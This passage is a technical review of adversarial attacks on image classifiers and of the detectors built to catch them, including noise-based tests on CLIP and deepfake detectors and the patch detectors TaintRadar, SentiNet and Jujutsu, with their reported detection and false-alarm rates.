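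In laboratory tests, images usually reach the detector exactly as the attacker made them. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, studied more realistic conditions. They used deepfake detectors, which classify images as real or fake, and disturbed the images with a 3-by-3 median filter. Their score is the size of the resulting change in the "fake" logit.

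In a pilot with 100 images per category, one detector's logit moved by an average of 31.06 for attacked images and 0.85 for real ones. The detector was a linear probe, a single trained layer on top of a frozen CLIP network. When the researchers converted the logits to probabilities and back, rounding reduced the shift of about 31 to 0.30, less than the shift for real images.

They then tried more varied images and attacks, and JPEG compression at quality 80 out of 100. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, for the linear probe and for EFFORT, the best of six detectors that adapt the same CLIP network in different ways.

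| Attacked images | Linear probe, uncompressed | Linear probe, JPEG 80 | EFFORT, uncompressed | EFFORT, JPEG 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own competition images | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Other AI-generated images | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Face swaps | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Faces with altered expressions | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The pilot's 36-fold difference between averages therefore did not lead to reliable detection of individual images. On compressed face swaps, the linear probe was barely better than guessing. Detection worked best on the competition images, even though the researchers had designed those attacks to survive JPEG compression.

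Stronger compression removed the signal. For face swaps, EFFORT's AUROC was 0.85 at quality 95, 0.69 at quality 80 and 0.47 at quality 70, and no combination of filters gave a usable result at quality 70 or below. Kim and colleagues point out that JPEG compression already smooths the image, which leaves little of the perturbation for a small median filter to remove.

Compression can also make benign images look attacked. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues cropped each image in three ways and recorded how each crop changed the probabilities from eight detectors. A classifier trained on these 24 changes reached an AUROC of 0.981 in the laboratory. On the competition's test set, it wrongly flagged 6.7% of real images with an estimated JPEG quality of at least 90, but 87.2% of those below 50. A defender who sets thresholds on clean files could therefore get far more false alarms than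 expected on compressed ones.

The reaction also depends on which network the attacker used. When Kim and colleagues attacked the detector SigLIP+DINOv2, filtering separated the attacked images from clean fakes with an AUROC of 0.997 on that detector. On another detector, GenD-DINOv3, the AUROC for the same images was 0.384, so they tended to score lower than clean fakes. This suggests that a defender should measure the reaction on the network under attack, though even there it is not always strong. For attacks on a third detector, ForAda, the AUROC on ForAda itself was only 0.642.

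### Attacked images that react too little

Recent work on CLIP challenges the assumption that attacked images react more than benign ones. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, added uniform noise to images and measured how far CLIP's image features moved, relative to their length:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Xing and colleagues compared benign images with images attacked by untargeted PGD, taking 100 images from each of 16 collections. Weak noise moved the features of attacked images unusually little, which the researchers call "false stability". Only strong noise moved those features disproportionately far.

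They explain it with a linear approximation. PGD moves the image in the direction that increases the classification loss fastest. They argue that this makes the attacked image sensitive to changes in that direction but insensitive to random noise, which has only a tiny component along it. The argument seems incomplete because a strong response in one direction does not by itself weaken the response in all the others, so the measurements are better evidence than the derivation.

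In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured the effect over a wider range of noise strengths. With weak noise, attacked images drifted slightly less than benign ones, but as the noise grew, they drifted much more. The same reversal appeared with Gaussian noise, with changes to colour and geometry, and with attack limits of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They interpret this as a sign that an attacked image sits in a small, fragile region of feature space, and that strong noise can push it out but weak noise cannot. This region resembles an adversarial cone in which the image can move a little without leaving.

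If this pattern holds for the log-odds too, the test that Roth and colleagues proposed depends heavily on the strength of the noise. The test flags only unusually large gains by another class, so it would miss an attacked image that reacted unusually little. Near the point where the curves cross, the size of the reaction would barely help distinguish attacked images from clean ones. A majority vote over several noise strengths could also give the wrong answer if most of them were too weak.

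But feature drift measures how far the features move in any direction, while the noise test averages a signed change over many noisy copies. Suppose noise moves a benign image's features by 0.15 in a new random direction each time. It moves an attacked image's features by only 0.10, but 0.03 of that is always towards the true label. The attacked image drifts less, so it looks more stable. Averaging over 256 copies, however, shrinks the benign image's movement to about 0.009 and preserves the attacked image's 0.03 shift towards the true label. False stability therefore doesn't refute the noise test, although neither Xing and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues measured the log-odds that would show whether the test works on CLIP.

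Both groups used drift to decide when to intervene. Xing and colleagues' defence adds weak noise to an image and treats the image as attacked if its drift is below a threshold. It then changes that image's pixels to push its features as far as possible from their current position. Malik and colleagues tested this defence on eight image collections, where undefended CLIP was 76.1% accurate on benign images and almost never right on attacked ones.

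| When the defence intervenes | Accuracy on benign images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 21.3% | 70.9% |
| When drift under weak noise is low | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| When drift under strong noise is high | 73.2% | 69.6% |

Accuracy on attacked images hardly differed between the two rules, so weak noise identified most of the attacks that the defence could repair, but it also flagged many benign images. The rule based on strong noise (24/255) flagged fewer, but its false positive rate of 9.7% was still far above the rates that Roth and colleagues reported. The attackers in these experiments did not know about the defence.

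Strong noise alone also restored many labels. When Malik and colleagues added noise of 48/255 to every image, accuracy on attacked images rose from 0.01% to 60.5%. Roth and colleagues had found that noise did not generally restore the true label on their much smaller CIFAR-10 network, so recovery probably depends on the network as well as the noise.

In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the defence based on weak noise did much worse on ImageNet. With a perturbation limit of 4/255 and 50 attack steps, it classified 25.4% of images correctly under targeted PGD and 6.2% under a targeted version of AutoAttack, a stronger standard attack. Its accuracy on benign images was 40.9%, compared with 63.9% for undefended CLIP. These figures depend on both detection and repair, so they do not show how many attacks the defence detected.

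Malik and colleagues also tested two adversarially trained CLIP models. Attacked and benign images drifted by similar amounts in these models at all the noise strengths they tried, so drift could not be used to tell them apart. They suggest that adversarial training removes the fragile regions where attacked images would otherwise end up.

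## Where in the image the suppression comes from

A logit's value does not show which pixels lowered it, so researchers remove part of the perturbation and run the classifier again, or follow gradients from the logit back to positions in the image. Most do this to explain how attacks work, but Li and colleagues also use the location as evidence of an attack. Their claim is about patches, while the most detailed measurements of location are for perturbations spread across the whole image.

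### Removing the perturbation one cell at a time

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, divided ImageNet images into cells of 13 by 13 pixels. They took a successful targeted attack, removed the perturbation from one cell, left it in place everywhere else and ran the classifier on the result. For each cell, they recorded how far the true label's logit recovered and how far the target's logit fell:

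d₀ = max(z_true without the cell's perturbation − z_true, ξ)

dₜ = max(z_target − z_target without the cell's perturbation, ξ)

Here ξ is a small positive number that stands in for negative values, which occur when a cell's perturbation was working against the attack. The promotion-suppression ratio compares the two changes:

r = log₂(dₜ / d₀)

Xu and colleagues call a cell's perturbation suppression-dominated if r is below −1, which means it lowers the true logit more than twice as much as it raises the target's. They call it promotion-dominated if r is above 1, and balanced if r is in between.

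Suppose the attacked cat photograph has logits of 4 for cat and 8 for toaster. Removing the perturbation from a cell on the cat's face changes them to 4.6 and 7.8, so d₀ is 0.6, dₜ is 0.2 and r is log₂(1/3), or about −1.6, which makes the cell suppression-dominated. Removing it instead from a cell on the tabletop might change the logits to 4.1 and 7.2, so r is log₂(8) = 3 and that cell is promotion-dominated.

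The ratio depends on raw logits, so it has the reference-point problem described at the start. A second network could have the same probabilities but give both logits values 0.3 lower once the face cell is clean. The logits would then be 4.3 and 7.5, r would be about 0.7, and the same cell would count as balanced. The sum d₀ + dₜ is 0.8 in both networks, because it equals the change in the log-odds as long as ξ replaces neither term. Xu and colleagues measure a cell's sensitivity by this sum, which is safer than the ratio for comparing networks.

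The analysis covered 5,000 attacked images and four attacks: BIM, Carlini-Wagner, EAD and the structured attack. The last two favour sparser changes. EAD leaves many pixels untouched, and the structured attack gathers its changes into a few groups of pixels. Cells with larger perturbations tended to have higher sensitivity. The link was strongest for the structured attack and weakest for BIM, which changes nearly every pixel by a similar amount whether or not the pixel matters.

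Xu and colleagues used class activation maps, which are heat maps showing how strongly each location supports a given class, to relate the perturbation to the content of the image. They marked the top 30% of each map and calculated the fraction of the perturbation's Euclidean length inside that region. A perturbation spread evenly across the image would score √0.3, or about 0.55. The structured attack scored highest and BIM lowest, both for the true label's map on the original image and for the target's map on the attacked image.

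Xu and colleagues found that much of a global perturbation was unnecessary. They discarded the least sensitive cells, which together made up 30% of the total sensitivity, and reran each attack on the rest. On a ResNet, the Carlini-Wagner attack then changed about 21,000 colour values instead of 268,000 and still succeeded on every image, with a perturbation only 4% longer. BIM needed 61,000 values, succeeded on 96.7% of the images and roughly doubled its largest change to any one value. An attack that normally perturbs the whole image can therefore succeed by changing less than a tenth of it, although the changed parts need not form one connected region.

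The evidence on where suppression in particular happens is weaker, because it comes from individual images. When a Carlini-Wagner attack turned a Japanese spaniel into a "bullfrog", the suppression-dominated cells lay on the dog's face, and the promotion-dominated ones lay where a frog's face would be according to the map for "bullfrog". The promotion-dominated cells moved when the target changed. In another example, Xu and colleagues restricted an attack from "flatworm" to "knot" to the region that supported "flatworm". The largest perturbation in any cell rose from 0.25 to 1.2, presumably because the attack could no longer change the places best for promoting "knot".

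Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, question whether single cells are the right unit. Suppose an attack moves the log-odds by 4, but only if two cells are both perturbed. Cleaning either cell undoes the whole effect, so the one-cell method credits each with 4, for a total of 8. If perturbing either cell alone were enough, cleaning just one would change nothing, so neither would get credit. Wang and colleagues use Shapley values from game theory, which average a cell's contribution over all combinations of the others and give each cell 2 in both cases.

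For targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks, Wang and colleagues grouped neighbouring pixels whose effects depended strongly on one another. In ordinary ResNets, between 32% and 63% of these groups mainly lowered the true label's logit, and the rest mainly raised the target's. Adversarial training increased the share that mainly lowered the true label's logit in all six comparisons, to between 48% and 83%. The groups did not match recognizable parts. For example, one covered a girl's neck, some of her hair and other unrelated areas. Between 56% and 69% of the groups in ordinary networks lay mostly on the object, but the researchers had cropped the photographs to the object first, so a random pattern might have given nearly the same result.

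The two studies' findings thus conflict on whether the effective parts of a perturbation follow visible features such as a face. Both studies track only the true and target logits. If a perturbation also lowers "dog" and "fox", neither method shows whether the same cells are responsible.

### Why a patch might suppress many labels from one place

Li and colleagues argue that because a patch attack leaves the original object in view, the attacker has to lower the logits of many classes from one small region. A cat beside a toaster sticker still supports "cat" and, to a lesser degree, "dog" and "fox", so the sticker has to lower all three logits. In a benign photograph, by contrast, parts with different meanings, such as an ear or a tail, suppress different labels.

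An attacker who can raise the toaster logit far enough doesn't have to lower any other raw logit, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the suppression of many labels inevitable. *Adversarial Patch* suggests a similar explanation, that a patch works by being far more salient to the network than any real object. The paper notes that a training photograph often contains several objects but has only one label, so the network has to learn which object is the most salient.

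Their training objective, targeted cross-entropy averaged over many photographs, does give the attacker some reason to suppress many labels, because it pushes down hardest on the most probable competing labels. If the attacker trains the patch on 16 photographs with 16 different true labels, each of those labels gets about a sixteenth of the downward push at the start. With one photograph, nearly all the push falls on one label. Li and colleagues' argument is therefore more convincing for a patch meant to work in any scene than for eyeglass frames made to disguise one person, although they apply it to both.

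Results from Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, suggest that some patches do more than promote the target. They trained patches covering about 2% of the image to raise the target's logit and lower that of the class being predicted, then placed each patch in the corner of 100 new photographs. When they let the patch's values exceed the normal colour range, the classifier predicted the target in 89% of cases and never predicted the original label. With valid colours, it predicted the target in 74.1% of cases and a class other than the original label in 78.9%. Where it predicted a third class, the patch may have lowered the original label's logit below that class's, or it may have raised the third class's logit along with the target's. The success rates do not show which happened.

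The attacker changes only the patch, so every difference between the original and attacked logits comes from the patch. But a defender can only measure which regions of the attacked image lower each label's logit, and those regions can include parts of the original subject. In a photo of a cat, for example, the ears still count against "dog". The suppression will look concentrated in one place only if the patch's effect outweighs the suppression the cat already caused.

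### How TaintRadar works

TaintRadar uses the last convolutional layer, which is the last layer where the network's features still have positions. The layer consists of many feature maps Aᵏ, each a grid that records how strongly one learned feature responds at each position. In VGG16, the network that Li and colleagues used for scenes, the grid is 14 by 14, so one position corresponds to roughly 16 by 16 pixels.

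The detector starts by estimating the critical region. It takes the predicted label c, divides the logits by a temperature T of 2, applies softmax and computes

ℓ = log p_c

αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂ℓ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

N is the number of positions in a feature map, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The weight αₖ measures how much feature k contributes to the prediction, either by raising the predicted label's logit or by lowering the others. The temperature keeps the gradient from rounding to zero when the predicted label's probability is close to 1. The detector then scales L to a maximum of 1 and keeps the positions where L exceeds 0.15.

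Li and colleagues decided against detecting attacks only by covering the critical region and measuring how far the predicted label drops in rank. In a benign image, that region may contain most of the main object, so covering it can also cause a large drop. For example, "cat" drops a long way when the whole cat is covered.

The detector fills the critical region with random noise (or, for face recognition, with an average face), runs the classifier again and picks the K labels whose logits rise most. The region had been suppressing these labels. Adding the same constant to every logit of the covered image would not change which labels the detector picks.

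For each of these labels l, the detector maps the positions that lower its logit:

αₖˡ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂zₗ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Lₗ = ReLU(−Σₖ αₖˡAᵏ)

The minus sign comes from *Grad-CAM* (2016), a method for drawing heat maps of a network's decisions. It makes the map show the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in a label, instead of the regions that support that label. The detector converts each of the K maps into a mask, again with a threshold of 0.15, and keeps only the positions that appear in all K masks. It fills those positions, runs the classifier a third time and flags the image if the originally predicted label has dropped by more than ΔR places.

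Suppose K is 3, ΔR is 2 and the grid has six positions. The table gives invented suppression values, scaled so that the highest in each map is 1. The attacked photograph has a toaster patch in the bottom right corner, and the benign one shows the same scene without the patch.

| Position | Attacked: cat | Attacked: dog | Attacked: fox | Benign: dog | Benign: fox | Benign: toaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
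| Top left (ears) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Top centre (face) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Top right (wall) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left (fur) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Bottom centre (fur, edge of patch) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Bottom right (patch or table) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the attacked photograph, the bottom centre and bottom right positions exceed 0.15 in the maps for all three labels. The detector fills these positions with noise, which covers the patch. If "toaster" then drops from first place to fifth, the change of four places exceeds ΔR and the detector flags the image. In the benign photograph, no position exceeds 0.15 in all three maps, so the detector fills nothing, "cat" stays in first place and the image passes.

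With K = 2 and only the dog and fox maps, the benign photograph would have kept one position, the cat's face. Covering it might have lowered the "cat" logit enough to cause a false alarm. If K is too large, the detector can miss an attack, because the masks for an attacked image don't match exactly either, and their intersection eventually becomes too small to cover the patch. Li and colleagues set K and ΔR using only benign images, so that the detector would not depend on a known attack. They chose K = 9 and ΔR = 2 for scenes, and K = ΔR = 13 for faces.

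### Whether the regions coincide

Benign objects also suppress other labels, so the case for Li and colleagues' sign depends on how much the K regions overlap. They illustrate this with one benign photograph and one attacked photograph, showing two of the four suppression maps for each, but did not measure the overlap over a set of images. The maps focus on the same area in the attacked photograph and are scattered in the benign one.

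Their larger experiments do not test where the suppression comes from. Averaged over 200 images, support for the predicted label falls faster in attacked images as the detector removes the most important pixels, but this comparison does not measure the suppression of rival labels. They also report an overlap score, which compares the estimated region with the patch's true position. Detection rates exceed 90% in most of their patch experiments, which shows that the whole procedure works on those attacks but not which step is responsible.

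The best indirect evidence comes from the choice of K. On 200 benign images, the false positive rate fell as K rose, as expected if the regions for different labels only partly overlap. But that is much weaker than showing that the regions are scattered. If nine masks each covered 60% of an image independently, any two would share 36% of it, while all nine would share only about 1%. A detector that intersects nine masks can therefore leave a benign image almost untouched even if its suppression regions overlap heavily in pairs.

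The method itself also produces some overlap. The detector chooses the K labels because their logits rose when it covered the critical region, so their maps are likely to include parts of that region in both attacked and benign images. The weights αₖˡ add to the overlap because they are the same at every position, so a map varies across the image only with the strength of the features. If a patch triggers many features far more strongly than the rest of the scene does, it can dominate all K maps, whether or not the attacker designed it to suppress those labels.

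Patches do appear to trigger features in this concentrated way, at least early in the network. Han, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *ScaleCert*, located the 200 most active first-layer positions in each of 10,000 ImageNet images. In about 75% of patched images these positions formed a single cluster, whereas more than 75% of benign images had more than three clusters. They suggest that a patch has to produce strong responses early on, or its effect would fade as it passes through the network. Li and colleagues' claim lacks this kind of dataset-wide measurement, but the *ScaleCert* measurement counts strong activations, which may raise a label's logit, lower it or do neither.

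Suppression can be concentrated in benign images too. In a photograph of a small bird against an empty sky, nearly all the evidence against "aeroplane", "kite" and "balloon" comes from the bird. Faces are a more important case because Li and colleagues found that the intersection was relatively large even for benign photographs on the face-recognition network VGG-Face. This may be because the same features around the eyes rule out hundreds of other people. The result suggests that the scattering they describe depends on classes having distinct parts, and weakens when all the classes are variations on one object.

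Finally, the maps use raw logits, so a region that lowers every logit equally appears in all K maps. Measuring each logit relative to the mean logit would remove such regions. Using the predicted label's logit as the baseline would be worse, because any region that supports the predicted label would then appear in every map, and the maps would overlap even for benign images.

Larger collections of patch experiments record different quantities. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes PatchMap, a benchmark that pastes ten patches in three sizes at every second pixel position on 50,000 ImageNet images. It stores the predicted label and softmax confidences for each of more than 100 million runs of a ResNet-50. This data can show where a patch succeeds, but not which regions of the image lowered each logit.

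### Concentrated or dispersed attributions

Related methods assign each pixel an attribution, a score for its contribution to the label that the classifier does predict. If attacks concentrate these attributions in a small area, Li and colleagues' claim would be more plausible but still unconfirmed.

Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a wrong label depends on relatively few pixels. They used Integrated Gradients, which fades the image in from black and adds up the gradient along the way:

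IGᵢ = xᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αx)/∂xᵢ dα

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel i and F is the output for the predicted class. Jha and colleagues blackened the pixels with the highest attributions and checked whether the label changed. The table shows the results on ImageNet after they blackened the top 0.4%.

| Images | Labels that changed |
|---|---|
| Benign | 33% |
| PGD | 71% |
| FGSM (three strengths) | 71–76% |
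| DeepFool | 95% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97% |
| Toaster patch | 98.1% |
| Baseball patch | 99.2% |
| Banana patch | 99.7% |

The patches were the most fragile, and in the examples that Jha and colleagues show, most of the blackened pixels lay inside the patch. These pixels covered only a small part of it, since 0.4% of an image is about 360 pixels at Inception v3's usual resolution and the baseball patch contained 2,500. Smaller patches were also easier to detect than larger ones, which fits the idea of concentration.

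For the global attacks, a simpler explanation is that the images lie close to a decision boundary, which would account for why DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images are much more fragile than PGD images. A detector that flagged every change of label at this setting would also wrongly flag a third of normal images.

The experiment also leaves out suppression. Jha and colleagues considered only pixels with positive attributions, because they would have had to repeat a test of the negative ones for every alternative label. TaintRadar does roughly that for its K labels.

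Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, describe the opposite pattern with the same attribution method. In their example heat maps of ImageNet photographs, positive attributions were spread over more pixels after an untargeted PGD attack than before it. Both findings can be true, because an attacked image may have faintly positive scores almost everywhere and still get its label from a few hundred pixels with much higher scores. But the heat maps are weak evidence against Li and colleagues' claim, since they show only a handful of images, none with a patch.

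"Dispersion" can also refer to how much the scores vary in value. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) blanked out one pixel at a time, recorded how much the predicted class's probability fell, and calculated the interquartile range of these scores. Carlini-Wagner images usually had a wider range than benign ones. The interquartile range doesn't depend on where the scores are in the image, so shuffling them would not change it.

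Yang and colleagues found that the difference shrank for high-confidence attacks, and they added scores from the network's hidden layers to compensate. Bhusal and colleagues later tested a version without hidden layers that used Integrated Gradients. Its average AUROC was 0.90 on handwritten digits but only 0.51 and 0.61 on two CIFAR-10 networks, so a wide range of scores is not a general sign of an attack.

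Covering parts of the image gives more direct evidence about patches. In an experiment reported in *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), researchers slid a cover across images of handwritten digits and recorded the predicted label at every position. In a typical attacked image, every position that hid the whole patch restored the true label, and these positions formed one compact block. Most benign images had only scattered disagreements among the predictions, although a few had large clusters of wrong ones. The block shows that the patch caused the target's lead over the true label, but it doesn't show how the patch affected the logits of the other eight digits.

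Karmon and colleagues' gradient measurements seem to contradict all this. They took 2,800 patched images and repeatedly adjusted all the pixels to move the classification either towards the original label or away from the target. In each image, they then found the patch-sized window with the largest adjustments. About 2.7% of randomly chosen windows would have overlapped the patch in the corner. When they ranked windows by the largest single adjustment, at most 0.7% of the top windows overlapped it. When they ranked them by the sum of the adjustments, about 0.1% did for patches with unrestricted colours and 5% for patches with valid colours. They concluded that the patch is not particularly salient to the network, contrary to the explanation in *Adversarial Patch*.

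But Jha and colleagues made their baseball patch with the same method, and blackening its most important pixels almost always changed the label. The two results probably differ because the studies measure different things. A gradient shows the effect of a small change, and a patch can push the network's features so far that small changes hardly matter, even though removing the patch would change the output a lot. In one of Karmon and colleagues' examples, the easiest way to recover the killer whale label was partly to strengthen the whale in the image. Integrated Gradients avoids some of this problem by adding up gradients as the image goes from black to its actual pixel values. TaintRadar uses gradients only at the actual image, but multiplies them by the strength of the features at each position, so a patch with strong features can still stand out on its maps when small changes to its pixels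 would have little effect.

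## How well overlapping suppression detects patches

TaintRadar covers the area of an image where several labels' suppression maps overlap, and flags the image if the predicted label then drops sharply in rank. Li and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs and on faces, with digital and printed attacks. On ImageNet it detected about 93% of successful patch attacks on average, with a false positive rate of about 6%. It detected only 73% of attacks that used adversarial glasses.

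### Patches on ImageNet photographs

The classifier was VGG16, and every attack targeted the label "toaster". Li and colleagues chose K = 9 suppression maps and a permitted drop of ΔR = 2 places by aiming for a false positive rate of 6% on 200 benign photographs. The detector wrongly flagged 25 of 400 other benign photographs, or 6.25%. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 9%. VGG16 had apparently classified all 400 correctly, so the figure leaves out photographs that the network misclassifies.

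The researchers then made 36 kinds of patch and tried each on 400 photographs. They varied the patch's size and position, the number of photographs they trained it on, and whether they trained it at one size or several. A patch trained on 16 photographs has to work in more varied scenes than one trained on a single photograph, and training at several sizes helps it work from different distances. The sizes appear to be fractions of the image's width. If so, round patches of size 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 cover about 3%, 7% and 13% of the image. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that TaintRadar detected.

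| Position | Size | One size, 1 photo | One size, 4 photos | One size, 16 photos | Several sizes, 1 photo | Several sizes, 4 photos | Several sizes, 16 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom right | 0.2 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 80.0 | 100 | 95.8 |
| Bottom right | 0.3 | 98.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 99.1 | 97.3 |
| Bottom right | 0.4 | 91.5 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 88.3 |
| Random | 0.2 | 95.3 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 79.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 |
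| Random | 0.3 | 95.2 | 98.5 | 95.1 | 93.9 | 96.4 | 95.1 |
| Random | 0.4 | 88.3 | 95.8 | unclear | 82.1 | 88.9 | 80.8 |

The unclear entry is probably a SentiNet result printed in TaintRadar's column by mistake. SentiNet is an earlier detector that Li and colleagues ran on the same attacks. For that setting, they give 71.18% for TaintRadar and 8.25% for SentiNet. But 71.18% is also SentiNet's figure for the matching patches trained at several sizes, and SentiNet's other eight figures for randomly placed patches are the same in both halves of the table. TaintRadar's other 35 results average 93.2%, which fits the "more than 93%" in the paper's introduction.

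TaintRadar's five lowest detection rates are all for patches trained at several sizes. Three of them are at size 0.2, where only 19 to 62 of the 400 attempts succeeded, so chance may explain part of the drop. Chance cannot explain the other two, 82.1% and 80.8% at size 0.4, because those attacks succeeded on more than 97% of the photographs.

Li and colleagues attribute the lower detection rates at random positions to patches that land on the main object. This makes sense, since the detector relies on another label overtaking "toaster" once the patch is covered. If the patch has hidden the cat, little in the image supports another label.

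If patches meant for any scene suppress more labels, this method should detect them more easily. The results only weakly support this. The average detection rate was 90.3% for patches trained on one photograph, 96.4% for four and 93.0% for 16, leaving out the unclear entry. Li and colleagues give no detection rate for the simpler version that covers only the critical region. That rate could have shown how much the overlap contributes.

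### How many labels to compare

Comparing more labels reduces false alarms but leaves less overlap to hide a patch. Suppose each position inside a patch has a 95% chance of appearing in any one map, independently of the other maps. About 63% of the patch would remain in the overlap of 9 maps, 51% in the overlap of 13 and 21% in the overlap of 30.

A defender who has only benign images can measure how much raising K reduces false alarms, but not how many attacks the chosen K will miss. Li and colleagues therefore stop raising K when the false positive rate is close to its minimum. They then choose the smallest ΔR that keeps false alarms at an acceptable level.

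On ImageNet, when the researchers lowered the false positive rate from 6% to 3%, the detection rate fell by at most 4 percentage points.

### Glasses and printed patches

The face-recognition test used VGG-Face, which distinguishes 2,622 celebrities. To make it label other people "A.J. Buckley", Li and colleagues digitally added adversarial glasses to 1,000 photographs of 20 people, and 978 of the attacks succeeded. With K = ΔR = 13, TaintRadar detected 73.42% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 5.50% of 200 benign photographs.

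The researchers attribute the lower detection rate partly to the large overlap in benign faces, which means the detector has to allow bigger drops in rank. The glasses also hide the area around the eyes, which VGG-Face uses to recognize the wearer.

For a physical test, they filmed a banana with and without a printed toaster patch beside it, in five videos each. VGG16 classified 598 of the 600 frames with the patch as "toaster" and all 600 benign frames correctly. With the same parameters as for the digital patches, TaintRadar detected 88.63% of the 598 attacked frames and wrongly flagged one of the 600 benign frames (0.17%). The false positive rate was probably this low because every benign frame showed the same banana, since the same parameters gave 6.25% on varied photographs.

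Li and colleagues suggest judging five consecutive frames together. If the detector's errors were independent between frames, a majority vote over the five would catch about 98.8% of attacks. But consecutive frames look nearly the same, so the detector is likely to miss several in a row.

They also printed glasses for three of the paper's authors and trained a network to recognize those three people among 143. TaintRadar detected 79.78% of the frames in which the glasses fooled the network. One pair fooled it in only about 5% of frames, so nearly all the evidence comes from the other two pairs.

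Although TaintRadar looks for suppression from one place, it detected 91.5% of attacks that used two copies of the same patch, one on the left and one on the right. Identical patches should suppress the same labels, so every suppression map can include both places, and the overlap then covers both. Two different patches that suppress different labels would be a harder test. Changing the patch's shape made little difference; TaintRadar detected 92.31% of star-shaped patches and 90.5% of lightning-shaped ones.

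### Attackers who know the detector, and scattered stickers

Li and colleagues also attacked their own detector, TaintRadar. In one test, they chose an easy target, a label that already ranked high for the photographs under attack. TaintRadar detected 91.78% of 766 successful attacks when each patch had to work on different kinds of subject, but only 68.44% of 789 when each patch had to work on one kind.

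Attacks that tried to mislead the detector, TaintRadar, about the critical region succeeded less than 10% of the time. An end-to-end attack, which targeted the classifier and TaintRadar together, succeeded on 25% of 200 images. That figure is hard to interpret because, without TaintRadar, the attacked images caused 79 misclassifications but never produced "toaster", the attacker's target label.

They concede that the method does not work for small stickers scattered over a road sign. Road-sign classifiers commonly shrink images to 32 by 32 pixels, so each sticker covers only a few pixels, and the last convolutional layer is too coarse to locate it. If the network shrank images as much as VGG16 does, that layer would have a grid of only 2 by 2 positions, and a single position would cover stickers as well as a large part of the sign.

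Running time is less of an obstacle. TaintRadar added about 79 milliseconds per image on a 2018-era graphics card, and each further label added about 4 milliseconds. SentiNet took 7.73 seconds per image on the same machine.

### Checking whether a patch works on other images

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses a different sign of attack, which is whether part of an image changes the classifier's prediction when the defender pastes it onto another photograph. A patch made to work in any scene should do this, whereas a cat's ear will rarely make the classifier label a photograph of a boat as a cat.

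SentiNet first finds the region that most supports the predicted label and removes any parts that also support other likely labels. It pastes this region onto 100 benign photographs and counts how many the classifier then gives the original image's predicted label. A large benign region can also change labels by hiding the main object, so SentiNet also pastes noise of the same shape onto the photographs and records the classifier's average confidence. A patch typically changes many labels, while noise of the same shape leaves the classifier confident. SentiNet flags images whose two scores fall outside the normal range for benign images.

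Chou and colleagues attacked VGG16 with a toaster patch that covered about 25% of each photograph. SentiNet detected 98.5% of successful attacks at a false positive rate of 4.8%. With a printed patch beside a banana, it detected 93.7% at a false positive rate of 9.8%.

When Li and colleagues ran SentiNet on their own patches, its detection rate depended heavily on how general the patch was. For patches of size 0.4 in the bottom right corner, trained at one size on 16 photographs, SentiNet detected 99.75% and TaintRadar 97.25%. For patches trained on one photograph, SentiNet detected 57.25% and TaintRadar 91.5%. On the glasses, SentiNet detected only 0.72% of attacks at a false positive rate of 2%, so it flagged attacked faces less often than benign ones. SentiNet's principle explains this failure, since glasses designed for one person need not make the classifier identify anyone else as A.J.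 Buckley.

The comparison at random positions is less reliable because the SentiNet figures are repeated. For the smallest patches trained on one photograph at several sizes, 62 attacks succeeded, so the reported detection rate of 29.91% would mean that SentiNet detected 18.5 of them. For the matching patches trained at one size, 234 attacks succeeded, and 70 detections would give 29.91%. The results for patches trained at one size were probably copied into the half of the table for patches trained at several sizes.

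*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) refines the pasting test. Its detector draws a box around the most influential part of the image and pastes the contents onto the least important part of each of two benign photographs, to avoid hiding the main object. If the classifier gives both photographs the same label as the original image, the detector treats that image as suspicious. A generative network then replaces the contents of the box in the original image with a plausible background. If the label stays the same, the detector treats the image as benign, which removes many false alarms caused by benign objects.

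The table compares the three detectors. Only results from the same group of researchers are directly comparable, because the groups tested different patches and networks.

| Detector | Tested by | Network | Attack | Attacks detected | Benign images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaintRadar | Li and colleagues | VGG16 | Patches, about 3–13% of the image | 93.2% on average | 6.25% |
| SentiNet | Chou and colleagues | VGG16 | Patch, about 25% of the image | 98.5% | 4.8% |
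| SentiNet | Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Patches, 5–7% of the image | 73.04% | 7.66% |
| Jujutsu | Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Patches, 5–7% of the image | 96.89% | 1.74% |
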